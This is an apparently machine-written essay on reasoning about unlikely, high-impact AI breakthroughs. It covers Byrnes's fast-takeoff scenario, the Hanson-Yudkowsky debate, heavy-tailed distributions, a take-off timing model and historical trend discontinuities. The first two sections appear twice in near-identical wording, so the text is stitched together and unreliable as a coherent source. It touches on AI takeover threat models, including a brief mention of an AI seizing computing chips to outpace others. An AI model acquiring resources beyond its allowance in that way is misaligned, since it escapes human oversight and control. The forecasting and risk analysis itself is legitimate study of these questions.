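# Hidden breakthroughs: reasoning about unlikely, high-impact discoveries that cannot be ruled out

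## What it means that a breakthrough cannot be ruled out

A hidden technique is a method that would work if someone tried it, but that no one has found yet or that its finders have not disclosed. Most such techniques would presumably change little. A few might matter enormously, and nobody can show in advance that none of these exist. The most discussed case is a decisive jump in artificial intelligence, where a single unknown idea makes an unremarkable AI system so capable, so quickly, that others can no longer match or check it in time.

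### Byrnes's scenario

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes such a jump in unusual detail in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text, to improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to come from a different basic approach to building AI, with a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

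In his scenario, a small group works on this approach while almost everyone ignores it, because it does nothing that language models don't already do better. Once it starts to do something impressive, he thinks superintelligence is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away, or zero to two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast built around language models, in which, by his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, though he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. The result would probably arrive before anyone had sold or even widely used an earlier version.

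The first of his two main arguments is that the brain proves there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that people have not worked out. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and on his account it is roughly one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. With no redesign of the cortex, people went on to invent farming, science and rockets. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a simulation that does what a cortex does, and nobody has.

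His other reason is that the design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defended an earlier version of the scenario, gave rough figures in the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. The genome holds 750 megabytes of DNA, at least 90 percent of it probably junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes and some 30,000 genes for the entire body. Evolution also had only about five million years after the split from chimpanzees, too little time to add much complex new machinery.

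The existence proof seems to me hard to dispute, but it does not establish the whole scenario.

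## What it means that a breakthrough cannot be ruled out

A hidden technique is a method that would work if someone tried it, but that no one has found or that its finders have not disclosed. Most such techniques would presumably change little, but a few might matter enormously, and nobody can show in advance that they don't exist. In the most discussed case, a single unknown idea gives an unremarkable AI system a decisive jump, which is a gain in capability so large and fast that others can no longer match or check the system in time.

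### Byrnes's scenario

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes such a jump in unusual detail. He guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text, to improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes expects it to come instead from a different paradigm, or basic approach to building AI, with a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

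He describes a small group working on this approach while almost everyone else ignores it, because it does nothing that language models don't already do better. Once it starts to do something impressive, he thinks superintelligence is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away, which would take between zero and two calendar years. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast built around language models. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. He thinks superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had widely deployed an earlier version.

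He gives two main reasons. One is that the brain shows a powerful learning algorithm can exist. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and he argues that it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Human brains invented farming, science and rockets without being redesigned. Dozens of theories purport to explain what the layers do, but they contradict one another. If one were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a simulation that does what a cortex does, and nobody has. So at least one powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

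The other reason is that the design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defended an earlier version of the scenario, gives rough numbers for this. The genome has 750 megabytes of DNA, of which at least 90 percent is probably junk, leaving 75 megabytes at most, and it has some 30,000 genes for the entire body. Evolution also had only about five million years after the split from chimpanzees, too little time to add much complex new machinery.

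The existence proof is hard to dispute, but the scenario assumes much more than the proof establishes. A working cortex does not show that a graphics card can do the same job, and Byrnes leaves the defence of that figure to other writing. A short recipe may still be hard to discover. A reader of the 2011 transcript argued that one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be harder to understand than a vast parts list containing ten. The same reader noted that DNA does nothing without a cell, which brings a great deal of machinery with it. The scenario also depends on the premise that language models will never get there, which Byrnes states as a belief and does not argue for in the essay. He expected events to settle the question quite soon.

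### Where the debate came from

The scenario is older than language models. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008 that a "fast, local" increase in capability, taking weeks or hours, was likely at some point in the development of AI. The increase would leave one system far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast". Hanson objected to "local" because he expected progress to come from many small insights spread over many teams, so that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

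Hanson argues from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a frequency, or base rate. In *Foom Debate, Again*, his class is the sudden, lasting increases in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. He counts three in the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went in that time without any such effect, so he doubts that an AI's ability to redesign itself would have one. Yudkowsky complained that this kind of argument turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison it prefers. Hanson himself calls the evidence useful but weak, which seems right. Three such increases in millions of years suggest that they are rare, but we can infer little from them about any particular decade, especially one in which thousands of people are looking for exactly this kind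 of advance.

Yudkowsky's 2008 version put great weight on an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it. Byrnes thinks this loop would only shorten a period that is already short, because the missing idea accounts for most of the gain in capability. A wiki entry, *Sudden emergence*, credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with that term for a jump to extremely capable AI from a run of mostly inconsequential systems. It is distinct from "explosive aftermath", which concerns what follows once such AI exists. People use "hard takeoff" for either one, and it is often unclear which they mean.

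### Four different statements

Some of the disagreement about hidden techniques comes from people asserting different things in similar words. At least four statements are in play:

- The technique is logically possible.
- No one can exclude it.
- Its probability is too large to ignore.
- It is likely.

Anyone who accepts a statement lower on this list should, given the stakes, accept those above it. Nothing follows in the other direction.

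Someone could claim that a team found the technique in 2011 and that its machine conquered the world the same winter. This claim is logically possible because it contains no contradiction, but anyone can rule it out by observing that no machine has conquered the world.

Suppose a stranger gets one guess at a random 128-bit encryption key. No one can rule out a correct guess, but its probability is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, and banks don't plan for it. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a less clear-cut case, in which a venture capitalist reads the business plan of UberTool, an imaginary company that intends to improve its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that the company has even that chance, since failing to refute the plan is not enough.

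Climate science has a good example of outcomes that are unlikely but too probable to ignore. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, says it is "very likely" between 2°C and 5°C, which the panel defines as a probability of at least 90 percent. Values outside that range therefore have a combined probability of at most 10 percent. The panel calls them low-likelihood outcomes but still includes them in its account of the risks.

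"Cannot be ruled out" describes the state of the evidence, and it is compatible with a probability of one in a billion or one in three. For instance, the IPCC does not rule out two metres of sea-level rise by 2100, and classes it as "low-likelihood, high impact". Yet 10 New Insights in Climate Science points out that the probabilities of such outcomes are not necessarily known to be low. The evidence doesn't constrain them well. So it is a mistake to read the phrase as either "this may well happen" or a polite no.

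Getting from the second statement to the third takes a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. People disagree about whether anyone should state one on such thin evidence. Katzav, a philosopher writing in 2025 about climate model predictions, argues that scientists should typically say how far an outcome is possible given what they know, and in some cases rank possibilities by remoteness, without attaching probabilities. Intelligence analysts have a different tradition. The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* recalls an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia, a question that may have had no answer yet because the Soviets had not decided. It argues that the analysts still had a duty to judge how likely an attack was and to find words that conveyed exactly that. Katzav's approach guards against false precision, but a ranking by remoteness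 shows only which of two dangers is more far-fetched. To decide whether either deserves a tenth of the budget, planners need at least a rough number, or a range.

A writer may make different statements about different parts of the same scenario. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm is likely, and "probably" within 5 to 25 years. He says only that he would not rule out the extreme case, in which a single training run goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within about a week. After a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that it seemed "quite unlikely" that one team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination in a few weeks. Hanson's claim contradicts the fourth statement but not the second.

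### Five questions inside one scenario

"Will there be a sudden breakthrough?" is too coarse a question to argue about, since a person can accept most of Byrnes's picture and reject the rest. It divides into five:

- Existence: is there such a technique within reach of researchers?
- Discovery: will someone find it in the period at issue?
- Warning: will they find it before weaker versions have alerted everyone else?
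- Speed: will it work fast on hardware that is already available?
- Decisiveness: will the gain be too large for others to match or check in time?

The cortex is mostly evidence about whether a breakthrough exists, and it doesn't settle whether one is within reach. Nature might use a technique that researchers could not reconstruct this century.

The likelihood of a discovery depends on the time span considered. Byrnes notes that language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so a lot can change in five years. He also concedes that researchers have not yet figured out how the cortex works, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. Some critics go further and say that if the technique existed, someone would have found it by now. The discoverer need not be human. Byrnes doubts that language models will make the discovery, but he isn't sure it would matter if they did, since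 his concern is the world that comes after it.

The most detailed objections to Byrnes concern how much warning there would be. A long reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* argues that an inefficient version of any new paradigm will come first, perhaps in combination with language models. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The two also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes says it needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The commenter estimates that going far beyond that level takes 30 to 300 times as much computing as reaching it, and adds that chess and Go programs as a whole spent many years passing through the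 human range. The commenter has the stronger argument about the order of events, since first versions of anything tend to be poor. But a poor first version is only a warning if people recognise it as one, and Byrnes compares the early stage of his paradigm to probabilistic programming, a niche field with a few successes and some enthusiasts that hardly anyone else follows.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold with the same hardware. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to do much more with a thousandth of that, about 2 × 10²², which would be a rise of more than a thousandfold from ideas alone. The measure works best within one paradigm, because the curves that relate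 computing power to performance can have different shapes in different paradigms, and then the size of the gain depends on the level of performance at which one compares them.

Cheap hardware makes it harder to tell whether a breakthrough would be decisive. If a few chips are enough, tens of thousands of groups could build the system once the method is known. That would make it very hard to stop, but rivals could also catch up quickly unless the first system's lead compounds. Byrnes thinks it would, because an AI that seizes some chips becomes better at seizing more. Hanson's 2008 list of what separates winners from losers includes leaks and shared standards, which narrow the gap, and resources that are easy to seize and defend, which widen it. Much therefore depends on how long the discoverers can keep the method secret.

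The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the five answers, as long as each one assumes a yes to those before it:

P(scenario) = P(existence) × P(discovery | existence) × P(no warning | both) × P(speed | all three) × P(decisiveness | all four)

Someone who assigns 0.5 to every factor gets about 3 percent. Assigning 0.8 to each gives 33 percent, and assigning 0.2 gives about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how people who differ moderately on each question can reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

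Using conditional probabilities can change the estimate a great deal. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, observes that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long are each quite rare. Multiplying three small probabilities as if they were independent would understate the chance of all three if any were positively correlated. A reader replied that the first two look strongly correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would provide both. Speed and decisiveness look correlated too. If each has a probability of 0.2 and they are independent, the chance of both is 4 percent. If a technique that works fast on cheap hardware would be decisive four times in five, the chance rises to 16 percent.

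## Heavy tails and what they do to forecasts

The probability we should give a decisive jump depends partly on how much ideas differ in value. American men average about 180 cm in height, and even the most extreme are within a factor of two of that. American cities, towns and villages averaged 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) warns that this average is useless for most purposes, because much of the population lives in cities that are several orders of magnitude larger. A forecaster can ignore the possibility of an idea worth a thousand ordinary ones if the value of ideas varies as little as height, but not if it varies as much as town population, because then such an idea may well exist undiscovered.

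### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers large, rare values. A tail is thin if P(X > x), the probability that a quantity X exceeds x, falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−cx), with c positive, as x grows. It is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every such exponential.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a very thin tail. Its density is proportional to e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A value more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 cases, more than five about once in 3.5 million, and more than ten about once in 10²³.

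A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. Such quantities tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. The tail is

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and μ and σ now describe the logarithm. With σ = 2, about one case in 94 is more than a hundred times the median. That is a heavy tail, though a fairly mild one, since the mean and variance are always finite.

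The Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, has a heavier tail still:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a,

for any x at or above the minimum m. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, however large x already is. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail.

The mean of a Pareto distribution is am/(a−1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. When the mean is infinite, any actual sample has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average can vary enormously between samples, so it is a poor guide to the next sample. The paper's estimate for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths relative to population, corresponds to a = 0.8.

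Cases above any threshold x also follow a Pareto distribution, with minimum x, so their mean is ax/(a−1). With a = 1.5, this is 3x. Someone who learns only that an advance is worth more than 10 should expect it to be worth 30, and if they learn only that it is worth more than 100, they should expect 300. Under a normal distribution, values more than 5 standard deviations above the mean are on average only about 5.2 standard deviations above it. So if the values of ideas follow a power law, an idea that beats the record will probably beat it by a lot.

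### How little a calm record rules out

In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, the top fraction p of cases accounts for a share p^((a−1)/a) of the total. The top 1 percent accounts for about 4.6 percent of the total when a = 3, about 21.5 percent when a = 1.5, and about 66 percent when a = 1.1.

If a = 1.5 and m = 1, the least valuable advance is worth 1 and the mean is 3. The probability that an advance is worth more than 100 is 100^(−1.5), or 0.001. Such advances average 300, so they contribute 0.001 × 300 = 0.3 to the mean, or 10 percent of it. But the chance that a sample of 50 advances contains none of them is 0.999⁵⁰, about 95 percent.

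With a = 1.1 the problem is much worse. Values above 100 supply 63 percent of the mean, yet 73 percent of samples of 50 still contain none. The true mean is 11, but a historian with one of those samples would typically calculate an average of about 4.

A record without extreme values should therefore do little to change a forecaster's view of the far tail. Suppose a forecaster considers the a = 1.5 distribution and an otherwise identical one that stops at 100 equally likely. Fifty advances without a value above 100 would lower the forecaster's credence in the a = 1.5 distribution from 50 percent to just under 49 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take about 2,900 such advances, and few fields have a record that long.

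The record is more informative about moderate values. If a = 1.5, an advance has a 12.5 percent chance of being worth more than 4, so the chance that 50 in a row fall short of that is about 1 in 800. Such a record would be good reason to reject this distribution, along with its estimate for values above 100. A sceptic who wants to use the record as evidence against a hidden breakthrough would do better to look at the moderately large advances, because nearly everyone would expect the record to lack a giant one anyway.

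Long gaps between advances are also normal. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed more than 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks, including 385 AI tasks on which researchers had tried 10,439 algorithms. The waits between records had heavy tails, and most attempts fell within long periods of stasis. Records also came in clusters, which made them somewhat predictable in the near future but hard to predict further ahead. If every attempt were an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the number of records would grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, giving about ten in the first 10,000. Yin and Wang found that the number of records grew faster than this, but less than in proportion to attempts. These results are evidence against treating a long gap as the end of progress, but they don't show that the next record will be large, because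 they cover only the timing of records.

Small samples also make it hard to identify the type of tail. Clauset and colleagues generated artificial data from power-law, lognormal and exponential distributions, and with 100 or fewer observations their test could not reject a power law for any of the three. They then examined 24 real data sets thought to follow power laws and found that seven clearly did not. The evidence for a power law was convincing only for the frequency of words in English text. They could rule out a lognormal in just one data set, the sizes of web downloads.

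The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto distribution matters far from the data. A lognormal with μ = −1.17 and σ = 1.87 gives the same probabilities of exceeding 10 and 100 as the Pareto example with a = 1.5, and between those points the two tails stay within a fifth of each other. At 10,000 the Pareto probability is one in a million, about 70 times the lognormal one. At a million the ratio is nearly two million. Someone who has seen a few dozen advances, all worth less than 100, can't decide between these curves by fitting them. Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which mechanism could have produced the data. They also found that a power law with a cut-off, beyond which the tail falls quickly, fitted almost a dozen of their data sets clearly better than a pure power law. The efficiency of algorithms presumably has a cut-off too, since every task needs some minimum of computing, but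 nobody knows how far away it is for most of what AI systems do.

### Doubt about the model

A forecaster who starts with a thin tail can end up with a heavy one by admitting some doubt about the model. Suppose the forecaster is sure that a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean 0 but unsure of its standard deviation, σ. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) begins with the simplest case, where σ is equally likely to be higher or lower than the estimate by the same proportion. If the estimate is 1 and σ is either 0.5 or 1.5, the chance of a value above 5 is about 0.0002, nearly all of it from the wider curve. That is about 750 times the chance if σ were known to be 1. The mixture of the two curves has a larger variance, but that explains only part of the difference, because the chance is still about 55 times what a single normal curve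 with the same variance gives.

The full version lets σ take any positive value. Write λ = 1/σ² for the precision, and let λ follow a Gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, with shape α and rate β. Averaging the normal density over every possible λ gives a density for x proportional to

(1 + x²/2β)^(−(α + 1/2)).

This is a Student t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, and its tail falls off like that of a Pareto distribution with exponent 2α. Setting α = β = 2 gives an average precision of 1 and four degrees of freedom, roughly what a forecaster has after estimating a variance from four or five past cases. The chance of a value above 5 is then about 0.0037, some 13,000 times the chance when σ is known to be 1. The economist Martin Weitzman built his "dismal theorem" about catastrophic risk on this step.

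The estimate of the error may itself be wrong, and so may the estimate of that error. Taleb and Cirillo show that if every layer of doubt has the same proportional error, the variance grows without limit as layers are added. The effect is much milder if the errors shrink from one layer to the next. If the first error is 20 percent and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance ends up only 23 percent higher, but the average fourth power, which depends mostly on extreme values, still more than triples. They conclude that forecasters should treat the future as having fatter tails than the past.

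That conclusion holds only if σ can be arbitrarily large. The power-law tail comes entirely from the probability that the Gamma distribution assigns to precisions arbitrarily close to zero, which correspond to arbitrarily large values of σ. If a forecaster has good grounds for a ceiling on σ, the tail is thicker than before but still counts as thin under the definition above. For AI, it is hard to see what would justify a low ceiling. Extending a trend and taking the error bars from past scatter around it means treating σ as known, even though the scatter comes from a short period in which one paradigm supplied most of the progress.

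### Large, rare ideas and timing

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models how the size of ideas affects the date of an AI take-off. In the model, AI does AI research, so better AI finds new ideas faster. Ideas arrive at random, and each one multiplies capability A by 1 + h. They arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is the returns to research effort minus a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

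If all ideas are the same size, the total time is a sum of random waits:

T = e₀/q + e₁/(qρ) + e₂/(qρ²) + …

Here q is the initial rate of arrival, each e is an independent random wait that averages 1, and ρ = (1 + h)^ε is the factor by which one idea speeds up the arrival of the next. When ε is positive, the waits shrink fast enough for T to be finite. Capability in the model becomes infinite at time T, which is a sign that the model has broken down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to world population that became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

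For their illustration, Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 from a working paper by Chan and colleagues and start from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. If progress were perfectly smooth, T would be 16.65 months. If progress instead comes from separate ideas, T varies as follows.

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Mean of T (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Chance that T is within 12 months |
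|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14.0% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 19.6% |

With 1 percent ideas, T is the sum of hundreds of small waits, so their random variation averages out. With tenfold ideas, the first wait averages 15 months, the second six and the third two and a half, so T depends almost entirely on the first two. Either may be very short or very long, and since T can't be less than zero, its distribution stretches much further to the right. Larger ideas make both early and late arrivals more likely, and they also make the mean arrival later. Li and colleagues say these figures illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

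The result about early arrival also depends on what we hold fixed when comparing small and large ideas. The table fixes the initial growth rate of the logarithm of capability. It would be equally reasonable to fix the initial growth of capability itself. Ideas that raise capability tenfold must then be much rarer, and the first arrives after 58 months on average. Putting that rate into the paper's formula lowers the chance of arrival within a year from 19.6 percent to about 0.3 percent. Large ideas widen the relative spread of arrival times under either choice. I therefore have more confidence in the model's finding that lumpiness makes dates less certain than in its finding that lumpiness makes early arrival more likely.

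Progress that comes in larger jumps also gives less warning. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea arrive, knows the initial rate, and must decide whether ideas are arriving faster or at a steady rate, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. If each idea brings a 1 percent improvement, the observer can decide after about 6.6 months, which leaves about ten months of warning on average. With doublings, the decision takes 17.3 months and leaves 1.7 months. With tenfold improvements, it takes about 25 months and leaves roughly nine days. Real observers might do better by looking inside the laboratories, or worse because they don't see every idea.

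In this model, the take-off date is heavy-tailed because of doubt about ε, not because the sizes of ideas are heavy-tailed. When those sizes follow a shifted Pareto distribution, T has a Gamma distribution, whose tail is thin. A giant idea can cut the remaining waits to almost nothing, but it can't lengthen the wait before it. If ε might be barely above zero, however, the chance that T exceeds t falls only as 1/t, and the expected wait is infinite even though the take-off is certain to come. For one illustrative spread of values, given that ε is positive and progress is smooth, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it exceeds five years and a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten.

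The model also leaves out the time it takes to put an idea to use. If each idea speeds up research only after a fixed delay, however short, capability never becomes infinite in finite time. Growth can still be extremely fast. In a smooth version of the model with a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months.

### From skewed values to sudden jumps

When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is unusually large, the most likely reason is that one of its terms is unusually large. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes this "principle of a single big jump" as a cornerstone of thinking about heavy tails. For example, if two American towns had just over eight million inhabitants between them in 2000, one of them was almost certainly New York. With thin tails, both terms typically contribute about equally, so if two American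 men have a combined height of four metres, both are probably about two metres tall.

The values of ideas have a heavy tail, so if AI improves enormously, one idea will probably account for most of the improvement. The improvement may still be gradual, because an idea's value is the total it eventually contributes, and that total may take decades to build up.

Skewed values can arise through steady growth, without any jumps. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a mechanism due to Reed and Hughes in which many items grow exponentially and each stops at a random time. If every item starts at 1, grows at a continuous rate b and has a chance d per year of stopping, it must survive for (ln x)/b years to exceed x, which has probability x^(−d/b). The final sizes therefore follow a Pareto distribution with exponent d/b. With b = 10 percent and d = 15 percent, the exponent is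 1.5, as in the worked example above. The top 1 percent of items again hold 21.5 percent of the total, yet no item grew by more than about 10.5 percent in a year, and any that reached 100 took 46 years to do so.

Something similar may have happened in AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations. Their benefit depends on the scale of training, so much of it arrived gradually as computing budgets grew. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of how quickly each innovation's gains arrived, however skewed the gains are across innovations.

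The theorem in *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, applies when the individual steps of the walk have heavy tails. For AI capability, the steps are the gains within each month or year. A heavy tail in the lifetime value of ideas implies a heavy tail in those gains only if ideas deliver most of their value soon after someone finds them.

The principle also requires the terms of the sum to be reasonably independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence is possible before the principle fails. It fails in the extreme case where all the terms are equal, because they are then all large together. In AI research, computing power is an obvious source of dependence, because a larger cluster can make many methods more valuable at once. An exceptional year might then consist of fifty ordinary ideas that all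 worked better than usual.

A sudden jump is still possible. Some ideas deliver their full value at once, particularly if they run on hardware people already own, as Byrnes expects of his brain-like algorithm. But his claim is about one kind of algorithm, and a heavy tail in the value of ideas is little evidence for it.

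## How often one advance has broken a technological trend

Even when a few ideas account for most of a field's progress, the gains may come slowly. To find out how often a single advance has produced a large, sudden gain, we need dated records of many technologies. The main attempt to collect them is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, which last substantially updated it in 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, book production, syphilis deaths and the strength of chess programs.

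### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search for discontinuities, which are single advances that put a measure of progress many years ahead of its previous trend. In one example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the development came 95 years early.

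In general, if a measure goes from y₀ at time t₀ to y₁ at time t₁, and the old trend was a straight line with slope r, the size of the discontinuity is

D = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀).

If the old trend was exponential, with continuous growth rate g, the first term becomes ln(y₁/y₀)/g.

AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and as large if it is worth more. It also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning it clearly departed from an established trend. When data are noisy or sparse, a new point can land far above the best-fitting line even if nothing remarkable happened.

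They found 63 events that put at least one measure ten or more years ahead. Ten were large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
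| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
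| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The telegraph appears twice because the first cable failed after about a month, and messages went by ship again for eight years. Five more events were robust and worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, among them the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48 stood out only against unclear trends.

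In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. The average rate was one per trend every thousand years. These discontinuities made up 1.4 percent of new data points but 14 percent of total progress, so most progress still came from ordinary steps. Grace concludes that large discontinuities are more common than expected at the outset, though "still not that common".

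Growth also tended to speed up after a discontinuity. By Grace's quick tally, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, and afterwards it rose by 129 each year. If this pattern is real, someone who has just seen one jump should expect more fast progress.

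### Biases in the count

AI Impacts looked for jumps by gathering about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and favouring the ones that looked promising and had usable data. It therefore treats the frequencies it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Discontinuities were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends for a product's overall performance had a large discontinuity. Designers can often raise one feature a lot by giving up others. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, fired about 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of around one mile. But its payload was small and its barrel needed frequent replacement. Grace suggests that such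 a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Other choices lower the count. AI Impacts looked at some trends for only part of their history and did not finish investigating around fifty suggestions. Requiring a clear prior trend also excludes some famous inventions. The price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the printing press, but it had apparently dropped about as far not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The second drop therefore doesn't stand out in the short record available.

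The count also leaves out the first appearance of a new kind of thing, since any amount above zero is infinitely far ahead of a trend that has always been zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defends this choice by arguing that an invention that mattered should also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for most inventions, but the jump will only show up if somebody has measured the broader quantity.

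The choice of which curve to extend can matter more than any of this. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat in 1858. No long record exists for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. Measured against an exponential trend for those ships, it was 416 years early by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years early by weight.

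But the navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially. One over the cube of tonnage fell along a roughly straight line, which fits a hyperbola:

tonnage = 1/(c × year + d)^(1/3).

Here c is negative, and the expression in brackets reaches zero in about 1869. The curve therefore predicts ships of every size by that year, so a ship launched in 1858 can't be more than 11 years early. By weight, the limit is 13 years. The same choice of curve removes all 17 discontinuities in the two Royal Navy trends, nearly a fifth of the 88 that AI Impacts counted across all its trends.

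The hyperbola fitted the past well but did not predict what followed. The *Great Eastern* represented 400 years of progress at the old rate, but it took about 40 years for anyone to build a bigger ship by most measures. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who examined the same ship in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, found that other ships took 41 years to exceed its length. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, never filled its holds, and ended up laying the second telegraph cable in the table.

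### Nuclear weapons and a new source of energy

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the effect of one kilogram of that explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemists raised it from around 0.5 to around 2. The plutonium bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500.

The rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 years. The rise from 2 to 4,500 was about 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gets about 7,000 years, and other reasonable trend lines give more than 3,000.

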